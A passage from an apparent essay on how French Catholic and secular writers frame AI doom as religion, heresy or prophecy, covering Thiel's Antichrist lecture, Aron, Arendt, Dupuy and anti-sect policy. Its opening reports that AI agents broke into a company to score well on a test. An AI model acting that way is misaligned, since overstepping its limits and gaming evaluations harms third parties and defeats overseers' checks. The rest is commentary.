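This objection is on the merits, and it would be strong if AI doom required a machine with evil designs. But it requires only a machine that pursues a goal people gave it by means they did not intend, as in Durano's own example, where OpenAI set the test and the agents broke into a company to do well on it. Her article also contains a possible answer to the question about unplugging. She reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had asked the American government to slow AI down. If one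 company stops alone, its rivals can continue, so a company that fears both the machine and its rivals would ask for a rule that binds everyone.

Durano's larger concern is the birth rate. She writes that extinction is no longer a risk but has already begun, with robots called on to replace the children people no longer have. She quotes Jean-Louis Constanza, a co-founder of the robotics firm Wandercraft, who said on the radio that countries chose AI fifty years ago when they stopped having children. She sees AI as a symptom of humanity giving up on its future. She may be right, but a falling birth rate and a machine that kills people are separate dangers that need different remedies. She takes the danger of AI seriously without examining how likely the forecast is to come true.

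### Heresy and superstition

A rationalist and a Catholic can both call a forecast religious and mean almost opposite things. To a rationalist, superstition is an error of reason. Someone who refuses to travel on Friday the 13th believes in a causal connection that does not exist, and once evidence disproves it, nothing in the belief is worth keeping.

Heresy is a distortion of a true doctrine, so an accusation of heresy makes sense only if the accuser believes such a doctrine exists. In *Pourquoi l'Église de Léon XIV dit non* (Gressani, 2026), an interview for the French journal *Le Grand Continent*, the Italian Jesuit Antonio Spadaro says that a heretic takes one fragment of Christian truth, detaches it from the rest and makes it absolute, until it contradicts the truth it came from. His remedy is to put the fragment back in its place.

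This difference affects the link between reading AI doom as religion and dismissing it. A rationalist who calls AI doom superstition has already judged it false, while a Catholic who calls it heresy has conceded that it contains some truth. Durano makes that concession when she writes that the stakes are eschatological. She means this seriously, because Christians do believe in last things.

Moreau, who teaches philosophy at the University of Nantes, applies the idea of heresy widely. IREL's *Conférence-débat avec Denis Moreau* (2026), a notice for a debate on his book, includes the publisher's summary. According to the summary, he argues that doctrines the Church once condemned keep returning in modern debates, often unrecognised. He sees the modern obsession with personal autonomy as a revival of the Pelagian dream of salvation without grace, and the refusal of parenthood as an echo of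 encratism, an ascetic movement of the first Christian centuries. Transhumanism is one case among many for him. He also finds heresies in self-help books, so his view of transhumanism need not come from any special hostility to AI.

According to the readiness link, this habit comes from secular culture. Moreau has it as strongly as any secular critic, but his comes from Church history.

### Rey and the serpent of Genesis

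The philosopher Olivier Rey gave a talk in May 2019 at a study day on transhumanism and the Bible, organised by the Université populaire du judaïsme in Paris. In the published version, *Le serpenteau transhumaniste* (Rey, 2020), he begins by calling the technology's most spectacular promises, such as immortality and uploading the mind, "not serious". He argues that people first called computers electronic brains, then reversed the metaphor and called the brain a computer, and from there concluded that engineers could connect and upgrade it like one. He adds that eminent scientists who support the promises often speak outside their field, and that money from large firms proves little either, because a project can be useful to a business even if it never succeeds.

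Rey brings in Genesis only after this. He reads God's ban on the fruit of one tree as a lesson that power includes the ability to refrain, not as a deprivation, since Adam and Eve have plenty to eat. The serpent presents the ban as a jealous ruler's trick and promises that they will be like gods if they break it, but they become slaves of sin. Rey thinks transhumanists make the same promise and that it would have the same result, with "augmented" people ending up as monitored animals, dependent on whoever supplies and updates their implants. He cites as an early sign a plan by Verily, Google's health subsidiary, to follow 10,000 volunteers for at least four years using wrist sensors.

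He ends with Gnosticism. In his view, modern Gnostics want to use technology to subject matter to the spirit, rather than escape from matter as earlier Gnostics did.

The order of Rey's argument is consistent with the view that doubt comes first. He could have rejected the promises without any biblical references, because his reasons for thinking them false are about brains, computers and money. He uses the serpent to explain why the promises tempt people and what they would lose by accepting them. But the order of paragraphs in one talk cannot prove the order of his thoughts, and he is attacking the hope of immortality rather than the fear of extinction.

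### Thiel at the Académie

On 26 January 2026 Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir, lectured on the Antichrist at a closed meeting of the Académie des sciences morales et politiques in Paris. According to a press report, *Peter Thiel comes to Paris to speak about the Antichrist*, his audience was a working group on the future of democracy, chaired by the former minister Hervé Gaymard. The group had previously heard 25 people, all French. The official who oversees the Académie learned of the invitation only at the last minute. The Académie's *Lettre d’information n° 935* (2026) covers a public talk given that day on Donald Trump's presidency, in which a former ambassador said Thiel embodied a libertarian and technological right. It does not mention the closed lecture.

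Thiel showed 23 slides while about thirty people protested outside, according to *U najuglednijoj francuskoj instituciji Trumpov donator održao predavanje o Antikristu*, an article in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list that relays Politico's reporting. He said that fear of nuclear war, climate change and AI could serve to control a "frightened population". Two participants found the talk disjointed, and a third admitted not understanding what it was about.

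Thiel's argument was easier to follow in his other lectures. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked* that Thiel expects the Antichrist to come as a protector who promises peace, safety and an end to technological risk, and who would use the fear of disaster to build a single world state. Thiel's example was the climate activist Greta Thunberg, and he paired her with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who campaigns on the dangers of AI and is one of the best-known doomers. The historian Joël Schnapp writes in *Peter Thiel et le fascisme de la fin des temps* that in Paris Thiel proposed adding totalitarian world government to the list of existential risks.

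Thiel therefore uses Christian eschatology against the doomers. On his account, a true warning would serve the Antichrist as well as a false one, so he does not have to show that their warnings are false. Thiel, an American who calls himself a Christian, is one of the clearest examples of someone discrediting fears about AI by putting them in a religious category.

In a review of a book about Thiel's political circle, La Vie des idées (2026) recalls that commentators called his lecture "halluciné" (deluded) or "technofasciste". Those commentators were deriding a man who wants AI to develop faster. Because their articles combine AI, the apocalypse and ridicule, a careless count would include them among French dismissals of AI doom.

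The invitation came from Chantal Delsol, a Catholic philosopher and member of the Académie. Months later she told the Chilean newspaper La Tercera that she had wanted her colleagues to see how mediocre Thiel's thought was, and how he misrepresents René Girard, the French thinker he claims as his master (La Tercera's *Chantal Delsol, filósofa*). She added that the left-wing press had naturally assumed she admired him. The participants' comments to Politico fit her account of the result, but they do not show that she intended it. Her explanation deserves some caution because she gave it after the scandal.

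In the rest of the interview, Delsol says that modern people killed God in the age of revolutions, took themselves for God and set out to create a perfect world, in imitation of the religion they had abandoned. She says that forms of pantheism followed the failure of Marxism, and cites Norwegians who put up a plaque for a vanished glacier. She reads revolution, democracy and environmentalism as substitutes for faith. This way of reading secular movements is the habit the readiness link describes, and it is fully developed in Delsol, a Catholic who thinks the trouble began when people stopped believing.

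### What the clerics meant by heresy

Two Italian clerics answered Thiel in *Le Grand Continent*, prompted by a seminar he held in Rome in March 2026 rather than by his Paris lecture. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the pope on AI, wrote first, on 14 March, as Thiel was arriving in the city. In *L'hérésie américaine*, whose title includes the question of whether Thiel should be burned, Benanti (2026) describes him as a political theologian at the heart of Silicon Valley. Benanti sees Palantir as the concrete expression of a worldview that challenges the "dogmas" of democratic modernity. This is a surprising use of the word by a friar, and it suggests that Thiel's heresy is partly against democracy.

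Spadaro, an official at the Vatican's department for culture and education, analysed Thiel's argument in detail after the seminar. Thiel starts from a verse in which Saint Paul warns that ruin will come suddenly when people say "peace and safety". Spadaro explains that Paul meant the complacency of a world that thinks it no longer needs saving, whereas Thiel applies the phrase to the United Nations, climate treaties and the regulation of AI. On Thiel's reading, anyone who calls for caution sounds like the Antichrist, and every objection counts as confirmation of the theory. Spadaro compares this to asking a man whether he has stopped beating his wife. He also finds the theology suspiciously convenient, since tighter international rules would constrain Palantir's business.

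A critic of AI doom can make the same mistake. If he treats every warning about AI as a sign of millenarian faith, he will see better evidence only as more fervour.

Spadaro told Gressani that rejecting Thiel's thought wholesale would also be a mistake. He said that Thiel takes biblical apocalyptic seriously and is right that some kinds of peace conceal injustice. Thiel puts the chance of an unjust peace at 60 per cent, and Spadaro responds to the reasoning behind that number. Spadaro had called Thiel a heretic, but this is consistent with examining his ideas under Spadaro's own definition of heresy.

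Schnapp also judges the lecture by the standard of Christian tradition, although he writes as a historian and published on the left-wing site Le Média. Thiel had told his Paris audience that he liked the French word "Antéchrist" because *ante* means "before". Schnapp replies that Isidore of Seville called this a simpleton's error in the seventh century, since the Greek *anti* means "against". His more important objection concerns the verse in Matthew that nobody knows the day or the hour of the end. Thiel used it to justify his search for signs, but Schnapp points out that Christian tradition, including Augustine, used it to rule out millenarian expectation.

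The Augustinian tradition offers another reason to dismiss AI doom, one that doesn't depend on secular rationalism. Catholics brought up on Augustine have learned to distrust anyone who announces the end of the world, and perhaps lapsed Catholics and their grandchildren have too. France has many people in all three groups. None of these authors reasons this way about AI, so this explanation remains a possibility, but it would produce much the same scepticism as the secular one and would be hard to tell apart from it.

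### A believer who fears the machine

A short post on a French Catholic blog fits the secular explanation worst. Two weeks after the Paris lecture, Plunkett (2026), in *Duel en vue entre le pape et les faux prophètes*, called Thiel a false prophet whose ideology mixes science fiction with "smuggled theology". He complained that Thiel treats researchers who warn about uncontrolled AI as soldiers of the Antichrist, and he sided with the researchers. He wrote that AI is developing at an unsuspected speed and that one of its own designers says it is capable of hostile reactions towards humanity, as in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He added that without care AI could bring disastrous surprises, and that Thiel says nothing about them.

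Plunkett fears a machine that turns on people. This is much closer to AI doom than a fear of surveillance or unemployment, though he does not predict extinction and his evidence is one unnamed engineer and a film. He takes the warning seriously and applies the religious insult to the man who dismisses the danger.

Like Spadaro, he thinks money explains the theology, and he says Thiel's prophecies are mostly a cover for his financial interests. Charlton (2026) makes the same charge in *L’Antéchrist, c’est les autres*, published in the conservative magazine *Causeur*, and describes Thiel as building the tools of the world order that Thiel claims to dread. An essay published by Homo Mimeticus (2026) proposes setting religion aside for a moment and seeing figures like Thiel as investors who want profit and technological domination. Secular left-wing critics of Silicon Valley had already reached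 this conclusion. Since a Jesuit, a Catholic blogger and a conservative magazine agree with them, distrust of the companies seems to explain the shared conclusion better than views on religion do.

### Voltaire's slogan against the machine

Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble collective that borrowed the title *Écrasons l'infâme* from Voltaire, is both anticlerical and hostile to technology. It describes transhumanism as the "cult of the Mother Machine" and traces it to an infantile need to merge with a greater whole. The collective combines this rationalist, partly Freudian critique of superstition with a demand for resistance.

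The collective Pièces et main d'œuvre complains that the Church does not object to new technology. It recalls a meeting in Grenoble on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, which the bishop attended without, as far as it remembers, objecting to anything. After the bishop left, a relieved researcher told his colleagues he had been afraid the bishop would say something. At another talk near Grenoble, a Jesuit physicist said that salvation was open to all souls, including those uploaded to the internet. Although the collective writes under Voltaire's slogan, it defends orthodoxy against the Jesuit, calling his claim a dualist heresy and remarking that it is lucky the Church no longer burns Cathars.

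Behind the jokes, the collective argues seriously that religion and transhumanism are not natural enemies. Promoters of transhumanism often dismiss their opponents as reactionary believers. The collective wants to oppose the technology without being dismissed in this way, and to show that some believers support transhumanism. In France, then, optimists about the technology can also use the charge of religion against people who fear it.

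Pièces et main d'œuvre fear that industrial technology will replace the human species with something manufactured, and they blame the people who want this. This differs from the doomers' fear that a superintelligence will kill everyone by pursuing a badly chosen goal. The group's text shows that writers can use anticlerical language and still be alarmed by technology, but it gives little indication of how the group would judge the doomers' forecast.

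### Dupuy's fixed catastrophe

In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy set out "enlightened catastrophism", a method that uses prophecy to get people to act against a disaster in time.

Dupuy starts from the observation that people often know a catastrophe is coming and still do nothing. He thinks more information will not help, because they do not believe what they know. A disaster seems impossible until it happens, and soon afterwards it seems a normal part of history.

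He blames the ordinary picture of time, in which the future branches and a catastrophe is only one possibility. If people prevent the catastrophe, it becomes one more thing that never happened. People don't fear a disaster enough when it might turn out never to have been real.

Dupuy therefore proposes that people treat the future as fixed, while remembering that it depends on how they react to the forecast. He calls this the time of the project. His model is France's postwar economic planning. The planners published a picture of the future that was attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to work towards, and their work made the forecast come true.

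Forecasting a disaster seems to break the loop. If people believe the forecast and act to prevent the disaster, it does not happen and the forecast turns out to be false. This happened to the prophet Jonah, who announced the destruction of Nineveh. The inhabitants repented and God spared the city, which made Jonah furious.

Dupuy avoids this problem by leaving a small gap in the fixed future. The catastrophe will happen unless an accident prevents it or, put the other way round, people keep avoiding it but an accident could always bring it about. Nuclear deterrence is his best example. He thinks it has kept the peace because leaders regard nuclear war as a fate that hangs over them, which it could not be if they were certain of avoiding it.

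Dupuy's thinking is apocalyptic, with a fixed future and a prophet to announce it, but its purpose is to prevent that future. A French reader influenced by Dupuy will not dismiss a warning as foolish just because it sounds prophetic.

Dupuy's theory applies only partly to AI. He developed it for nuclear war and environmental disaster, where the weapons exist and scientists can measure the damage. His method is meant for catastrophes that people already have good reason to expect, and sceptics dispute that there is good reason to expect a superintelligence. The theory also conflicts with the way many doomers talk. Coxon's ten per cent belongs to the branching picture of time, and on Dupuy's reasoning it encourages people to bet on the other ninety. An enlightened catastrophist would announce extinction as certain, and would lose all credibility with anyone who saw through the device. The theory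 is therefore evidence of how the French can use the language of the apocalypse, but not an endorsement of AI doom.

The philosopher Jean Vioulac (2025) also uses apocalyptic language without mockery. His *Géopolitique de l’apocalypse* opens with material change. The world's population has grown from 700 million in 1750 to over 8.2 billion, and forests have shrunk from 66 per cent of the land to 31 per cent since the early eighteenth century. Because this account of apocalypse begins with satellite data and land use, a secular reader cannot dismiss it as faith.

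### Which links hold

Moreau and Delsol weaken the readiness link more than any other link, because they find religion in secular doctrines at least as readily as the secular critics do, and in more places. Secular rationalism may still explain the habit in a writer such as Ben-Ari, but a Catholic education evidently produces it too. The two groups may share a religious vocabulary, since a French atheist and a French Catholic both know what a heretic and a false prophet are.

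These authors hardly test the classification link, because few of them classify AI doom at all. Rey and Pièces et main d'œuvre write about transhumanism, and the clerics write about Thiel. Durano comes closest to classifying AI doom, but even she applies the word "heresy" to people who hope to survive.

Critics who call AI doom religious do not always dismiss it. Plunkett is a clear counterexample, and Spadaro uses the harshest religious label but still goes on to examine the argument. Durano fits the pattern only partly. Her complaint that engineers present AI as a quasi-religious being helps her set aside the idea of an autonomous machine, but she also gives the non-religious reason that people make and program it.

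A handful of exceptions show that the link does not always hold, but it could still hold for most French writers on AI, who are neither Catholic philosophers nor enemies of industrial society. It could also hold for readers, who may remember the word "heresy" long after forgetting the argument that came with it.

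## French precedents in political thought and in the state's treatment of sects

Moreau, Delsol and several of the secular critics find religion in doctrines that do not profess any. They may have picked up the habit from French political thought, where writers have called socialism, communism and ecology religions for two centuries. The state could also have encouraged it, since French officials have warned the public about *sectes* for some thirty years.

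### Religions founded on purpose

The first French thinkers to call a secular doctrine a religion did so to promote their own doctrines. Henri de Saint-Simon wanted scientists and industrialists to run society, and his last book was *Nouveau christianisme* (1825). After his death his disciples organised themselves as a church, with Prosper Enfantin as its "Father". Auguste Comte, once Saint-Simon's secretary, founded positivism, which holds that only science gives real knowledge. He then founded a Religion of Humanity, which replaced God with Humanity and the saints with great figures of the past.

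According to a seminar text on Comte published by IREL (2026), a Paris institute for the study of religions and laïcité, such religions of humanity all keep the idea of salvation, as a promise and a goal. Their proponents suspect that most people's present ways of thinking are unfit for reaching it, and believe that civilisation, and perhaps the survival of the species, depends on getting the theory right. They also distrust rival religions of humanity and fear that moving closer to one would corrupt their own.

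A hostile observer could easily apply this list to people who work on AI safety. Many of them do think that humanity's survival may depend on clear reasoning, and that most people reason badly about it. But this only means they believe the stakes are high, as virologists and nuclear strategists also do.

According to Delumeau, Comte and Hegel both adopted the medieval thinker Joachim of Fiore's division of history into three ages. George Sand's novel *Spiridion*, which centres on Joachim, looks forward to a religion of humanity. Delumeau also thinks it fair to say that nineteenth-century socialism absorbed a secularised millenarian hope. Pierre Leroux, who seems to have coined the word "socialism", wrote that paradise must come on earth. Jean Jaurès expected that under socialism humanity would master things for the first time.

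French readers therefore had examples of secular religions whose founders accepted the name, which may have made the comparison occur to them more easily. Comte also fits poorly with the claim that a culture of science teaches people to scorn religion, because he wanted science to have a religion of its own. All these men hoped for a better world, and none of them predicted extinction.

### Aron's secular religions

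Raymond Aron, a liberal sociologist, turned the phrase into a criticism. He had taught in Cologne in 1930 and 1931 and then lived in Berlin, where he saw Hitler come to power. In 1944, in London, he published an essay on the future of "secular religions" in the journal *La France libre*. With Marxism and Nazism in mind, he proposed the name for doctrines that take the place of a vanished faith in people's souls and promise the salvation of humanity in this world, in a distant future, through a social order that people have yet to create.

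*Raymond Arons Konzept der „politischen Religionen“* (Seitschek, 2009) shows that Aron had been working towards this for some years. In 1936 he described Hitler as a prophet who promised Germans a millenarian future of purity and strength rather than wealth. In 1941 he wrote that these movements had a sacred book, a devil, saints, an interpretation of history and prophecies. By 1944 he was explaining their appeal by arguing that Christianity had weakened and that millions of people with monotonous jobs, lost in big cities, had no spiritual community except these movements. In his view, the crowds who cheered the false prophets showed how strong their longings were, even though those longings were directed at an empty heaven.

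*L'Opium des intellectuels* (1955) concentrated on communism. Its title turns Marx's remark about religion as the opium of the people against his own followers. Aron called communism the first religion of intellectuals to succeed, with the party as its church. On reflection, he thought it had the psychology of a sect rather than of a universal Church. The militant believed he belonged to a small elect on whom everyone's salvation depended. He also learned to repeat the party's current explanation even when it contradicted the last one, as happened over the pact between Stalin and Hitler.

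Both remarks describe how people behave, so one can check them. A few doomers may well see themselves as the only people protecting humanity from disaster. But a group that repeats contradictory explanations on command needs a party to give the commands, whereas doomers argue with each other in public about dates, probabilities and remedies.

Aron's definition fits AI doom badly, because the forecast contains no salvation and no social order to create. The hope of a singularity does contain a kind of salvation, but many of its advocates expect it soon, whereas Aron's doctrines put salvation in the distant future. Seitschek points out that nobody alive could expect to reach it. Such a promise can't be proved wrong in its believers' lifetimes, but a prediction that AI will end or perfect the world by 2030 can be.

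In other respects, Aron is the best support so far for the readiness link. He was an agnostic devoted to the Enlightenment and, according to Seitschek, saw religion as a remnant of superstition that the Enlightenment had not yet reached and that reason could and should overcome. When he called communism a religion, he was criticizing it as a rationalist, much as Allard would have.

But Aron had objected to communism before he compared it to a religion. *In search of limits*, a scholarly article on his use of the term "secular religion", finds his earliest critique of communism in his doctoral thesis of 1938. It considers this critique philosophically powerful and notes that it did not rely on the idea of secular religion, which appeared only in his wartime writings. However, Aron was already describing Nazism in religious terms in 1936.

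The article also describes the concept as a weak spot in the work of Aron, who usually defined his terms precisely. In a text published after his death, Aron (1990) himself asked whether his attention to secular religions had made him miss the essential point. He answered that he could hardly have chosen otherwise, given what was happening in Berlin and Moscow when he was young.

### How much of this is French?

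In the same text Aron named German historicism, Marx and Max Weber as his inspirations. The idea of a secular religion was also circulating in German before he used it. Seitschek's earliest example is Carl Christian Bry, who in 1924 counted communism and fascism among the "disguised religions" and remarked on how easily their followers changed sides. The novelist Franz Werfel called communism and Nazism substitute religions in a 1932 speech. In 1938 the Italian priest Luigi Sturzo wrote that Bolshevism, fascism and Nazism were, and had to be, religions. The political philosopher Eric Voegelin published *Die politischen Religionen* in Vienna that year.

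Bry, Werfel and Voegelin wrote in Germany and Austria, and Sturzo was in exile from Fascist Italy. In all three countries the churches had the kind of official standing that the law of 1905 had abolished in France. All four writers had seen enormous crowds saluting a leader. So had Aron, and his years in Berlin probably did more to suggest the idea to him than anything he had learned about laïcité at school.

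They also disagreed about religion. Voegelin thought that it belonged to human nature, so a political religion was a corruption of something real. Aron thought religion was a remnant of the past. They reached the same diagnosis from opposite premises, just as Moreau and the secular critics do today. Vazeux (2019), in *The Controversy Surrounding Political and Secular Religion*, writes that the dispute over this diagnosis divided French and German thinkers during and after the war and still occupies philosophers.

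A critic of AI can take the idea from Voegelin without drawing on French thought. In *Technological Religions*, published in VoegelinView, the sociologist Paul O'Connor, who teaches in the United Arab Emirates, argues that people have moved their millenarian hopes from politics to technology. He explains well why this happened recently. Earlier machines, such as the steam engine, mostly extended the powers of the body. Computers extend memory and reasoning, which people have long connected with the soul, so it is more tempting to treat them as spiritual. He writes mainly about the promise of abundance and endless life and hardly touches on extinction. He thinks technological religions could destroy as much human dignity and freedom as the political ones did.

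France's contribution, if it made one, may have been to keep teaching the idea of secular religion. Philosophy is compulsory in the last year of the general *lycée*, and Le Robert's *La religion*, a textbook chapter for those pupils, contains fifteen texts. Pupils read Kant, Nietzsche, Freud and Marx, none of whom was French, on religion as an illusion or a refuge. Later in the chapter, the fourteenth text is Aron on secular religion, and the fifteenth is the philosopher Catherine Kintzler on laïcité and tolerance.

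A pupil who works through this chapter learns in a few weeks that religion may be an illusion, that political movements can be religions, and that the state should be neutral. Such a pupil could plausibly grow up to write that AI doom is a religion. But the chapter also includes Pascal, Averroes and Spinoza on faith and reason, and a textbook doesn't show what its readers remember. To properly support a link between this teaching and a readiness to see AI doom as a religion, someone would have to compare French textbooks with those of other countries that teach philosophy at school.

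### Arendt's objection and Monnerot's reply

In the summer of 1953, Harvard University held a conference on whether the struggle between the free world and communism was basically religious. The political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had recently published *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, argued that it was not. She began *Religion and Politics* (Arendt, 1953) by pointing out the irony that people who called communism a secular religion were bringing religion back into public affairs, from which the separation of church and state had banished it.

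Anyone who derives the comparison between AI doom and millenarian religion from laïcité faces a problem. A strict supporter of separation wants people to settle public questions without reference to religion, but a critic who answers a forecast about machines by discussing heresy and the Book of Revelation brings religion into the debate.

Arendt mainly objected to what she saw as social scientists' habit of asking only what function a belief performs in society. If communism gives communists the comfort and solidarity that Christianity gives Christians, then by this method both are religions. She replied that Weber had based his type of the "charismatic leader" on Jesus, and that later scholars had applied it to Hitler without difficulty. Judged by function, the two men are identical, and Arendt wrote that only someone who refuses to listen to what either of them said could accept that result.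 In a later essay, "What Is Authority?", she added that being able to drive a nail into the wall with the heel of her shoe did not make the heel a hammer.

She also thought the method could be made to fit almost anything. In social science, she warned, "there is nothing that cannot be proved and very little that can be disproved." Marx had fitted history to class struggle, and she saw no reason why it could not be fitted to secular religions too. Thelot's six stages, which draw on both optimists and doomers, are an example of the problem she described.

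Arendt traced the method to Marx, who did not take seriously what people of any period said about themselves and looked for the real forces underneath. Critics who called Marxism a religion were therefore applying the same method to him. Hadjadji and Tesquet use it openly when they call ideology a veil and recommend examining Thiel's investments instead.

Arendt also argued that communism and religion differ in substance. In her account, theology treats a human being as a creature who asks questions and whose reason needs some kind of answer, while ideology treats a human being like a conscious falling stone that can observe the laws of gravity on the way down. She thought communism trained its followers never to ask religious questions, rather than answering them. She quoted Engels's joke that calling atheism a religion was like calling chemistry an alchemy without the philosopher's stone.

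"Ideology" would be a better word than "religion" for critics of AI doom to use. In one version of her paper, Arendt defined an ideology as an explanation of history by a single idea. The ideologist presents a process, "of progress or of doom", as necessary, and deduces everything from one supposedly self-evident premise. Some doomers come close to this. They think that competition between companies makes superintelligence inevitable and that almost any goal will make it dangerous, so nothing anyone does will help. But a doomer who puts the probability of doom at ten per cent, or who campaigns for a treaty, does not believe in a necessary process. The argument for doom also has several premises, and its opponents have attacked each of them.

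After Arendt cited and criticised his book on communism, the French sociologist Jules Monnerot replied in an open letter. The journal *Confluence*, which Henry Kissinger edited at Harvard, published the letter in its next issue. According to the introduction to the Spanish translation, *Religión y política* (2003), Monnerot complained that Arendt had defined neither religion nor ideology, the two terms on which the discussion depended. She answered him in the following issue, and the translator thinks she thoroughly refuted him.

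Monnerot nevertheless had a point, because anyone who says two things differ in substance should be able to name the substance. Arendt believed a religion had to involve God, and she was scandalised that a supporter of the secular-religion theory had approvingly quoted a colleague who thought God a late and dispensable addition to religion. Many scholars of religion would agree with the colleague, since some forms of Buddhism have no creator. Arendt's Spanish translator remarks that research on religious experience does not seem to justify her confidence.

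But Monnerot's demand for a definition of religion also applies to those who, like him, call communism a religion. A loose definition makes their claim true but uninteresting. If a religion is anything that gives people a cause and a community, then football clubs are religions, and so is AI doom for some of its believers.

Monnerot is also hard to present as a product of secular rationalism. He had belonged to the circle around the Collège de Sociologie, a group of French writers who studied the sacred in modern life in the late 1930s. He considered the sacred real and expected to find it in politics and the arts as well as in churches, so when he found it in communism, he was not accusing communists of a simple factual mistake.

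### Progress as secularised eschatology

Arendt was arguing against people who compared beliefs by their function, whereas Karl Löwith, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis, compared them by their origin. In *Meaning in History* (1949) he argued that the modern idea of progress is a secularised form of Jewish and Christian eschatology. The Greeks had mostly seen history as a cycle, but people learned from the Bible to see it as a single story moving towards a fulfilment. Modern thinkers removed God from the story but kept its structure, and still expected the future to give history its meaning.

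Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, answered him in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He argued that in eschatology an event breaks into history from outside and ends it, whereas the idea of progress projects into the future something already going on in the present. He also argued that the idea of progress had origins that didn't depend on the Bible. Astronomers had found that their knowledge grew as each generation built on the observations of the last, and writers had come to question whether the ancients were unsurpassable.

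Blumenberg did accept that Christianity had some influence, since it had taught people to expect an answer to what history as a whole is for. When the Christian answer lost its authority, the question remained, and thinkers stretched the modest idea of progress to answer it. He called this reoccupation, meaning that the new answer takes the old one's place without being descended from it.

The historian Delumeau gives evidence for both men. In support of Löwith, he cites the chemist Joseph Priestley, who thought that science would make people happier every day and lead them to a "glorious" and paradisiacal end, and who took the French Revolution for the earthquake foretold in Scripture. Delumeau is convinced that ideas like these linked millenarianism to the belief in progress. But he also contrasts the catastrophes of the millenarians with the gradual and fairly regular progress that Fontenelle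 and Leibniz described at the end of the seventeenth century. Some English millenarians of the eighteenth century then played down the catastrophes, which made the two ideas easier to combine.

All this is about hope, so it bears more directly on the singularity than on AI doom. By Blumenberg's test, doomers are still not eschatologists, because they expect the end to come from inside history, through companies, chips and programs that already exist in an earlier form, and they argue for it by projecting a process forward. An intelligence explosion would have ordinary causes, though it would be so abrupt that it might feel like an event from outside history.

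Reoccupation may describe the position of AI doom better than Löwith's line of descent. People in a secular country may still want to know how the world will end, but they can no longer ask a priest. A forecast about AI can answer that question instead, and attract the tone, the imagery and some of the devotion that used to belong to the religious answer. A critic who notices this is right about how people receive the forecast, but the resemblance does not show where the forecast came from.

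### From paradise to catastrophe

Aron and Löwith wrote about people who promised a better world. Applying their idea to people who warn of a disaster meant leaving out the promise, and the French title of Cohn's *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, *Les Fanatiques de l'Apocalypse*, may have helped. The English title refers to a hope, as do the five marks Cohn used to define millenarian salvation, while the French title refers to a catastrophe and describes the people who expect it as fanatics. Delumeau mentions the French title as an example of how often people have linked millenarianism with violence. He admired Cohn's book, but devoted his own to showing how much millenarianism there had been outside the violent movements.

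The essayist Pascal Bruckner echoed the French title in *Le Fanatisme de l'Apocalypse* (2011), whose subtitle translates as "save the Earth, punish Man". He accused ecologists of preaching guilt and penance, with humanity as the sinner and the planet as the victim. To count as believers here, people no longer have to expect a paradise. They only have to announce a catastrophe and tell others to change how they live.

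Bruckner's book is therefore a closer precedent for the attack on AI doom than Aron's. Like ecologists, doomers announce a catastrophe and want people to give something up, in their case a technology from which others expect great wealth. A French writer who had watched the quarrel over ecology would already have the argument and most of the vocabulary. The precedent also gives that writer reason for caution, because much of what ecologists say about the climate rests on measurements, which describing ecology as a religion does not refute. Bruckner's argument already had a rival when the book appeared, since Dupuy had been recommending the prophecy of doom as a method for nearly ten years.

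Jacques Ellul, a Protestant thinker and fierce French critic of technology, had applied the idea to machines much earlier. *La technologie, nouvel horizon du sacré ?* (Obadia, 2024) begins with a passage Ellul published in 1954. Ellul wrote that people who live among machines know that nothing spiritual is left anywhere, but they cannot live without the sacred, so they transfer it to the technology that destroyed it. He later gave two chapters of *Les nouveaux possédés* (Ellul, 1973) to "secular religions", using Aron's term.

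Ellul thought technology was more dangerous because people worshipped it. Someone who regards a machine as sacred will not want to limit it or switch it off. His version of the comparison with religion therefore gives no reason to stop worrying about AI, and a doomer could quote it with approval.

Obadia, an anthropologist at Lyon, is more cautious about what the word "religion" means in such sentences. He distinguishes two relations between religion and technology. In one, both exist and influence each other, as when Protestant churches use ChatGPT or a company sells a "Jesus-bot". In the other, technology merely resembles religion, and the speaker is using a metaphor. He thinks the metaphor deserves serious study, since digital technology arouses wonder and fear close to religious emotions. He also cites a literal case, the church of artificial intelligence that the former Google engineer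 Anthony Levandowski set out to found in 2017.

Most French statements about AI doom fall on the metaphorical side of Obadia's distinction. Unlike Levandowski's followers, doomers do not believe that they have a religion. A critic can still be right that they are mistaken, but he then has to say which resemblance to religion he means. If he applies Obadia's distinction, he at least has to recognize that he is making a comparison.

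### *Sectes* and the state

The French state's interest in *sectes* has little to do with Comte or Aron. In the mid-1990s, dozens of members of the Order of the Solar Temple, a group with apocalyptic beliefs, died in murders and collective suicides in Switzerland, Quebec and France. A parliamentary commission's 1995 report on *sectes* listed movements and sorted them into types, including "apocalyptic". The About-Picard law of 2001 made it a crime to exploit the weakness of a person in a state of psychological subjection. A government agency, MIVILUDES, monitors what officials call *dérives sectaires*, or sectarian abuses, and it warned the public about groups that expected the world to end in December 2012. In May 2024, another law made it a crime to put or keep someone in such a state of psychological subjection.

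The word "apocalyptic" makes the connection with AI doom look closer than it is. The commission used it to classify groups, but French criminal law deals with what people do to one another, and predicting the end of the world is not an offence. An official deciding whether a community of doomers was abusive would consider whether its leaders isolated members from their families, took their money or talked them out of medical treatment, not whether a superintelligence is likely to kill everyone.

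The policy could still have affected the public. People who remember the Solar Temple have reason to be uneasy when a small, intense group says the end is near. They would fear for the followers rather than feel contempt for their reasoning. That fear is a plausible cause of suspicion towards doomers, and a simpler one than the influence of secular rationalism on several generations of schoolchildren.

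In *« Sectes » et « hérésies », de l’Antiquité à nos jours*, Dierkens and Morelli (2002) write that the governments of four Western European countries, France, Belgium, Germany and Austria, were trying to define an official field of legitimate religion, consisting of Catholicism, Judaism, Protestantism, Orthodox Christianity and Islam. The authorities encouraged a struggle against other faiths, which they renamed *sectes*, and in some places set up special laws and bodies to monitor them. The historians contrast this with the United States, where the authorities refused to draw such a boundary. Since France was one of several countries to take this approach, it would not follow that laïcité was behind its treatment of sects.

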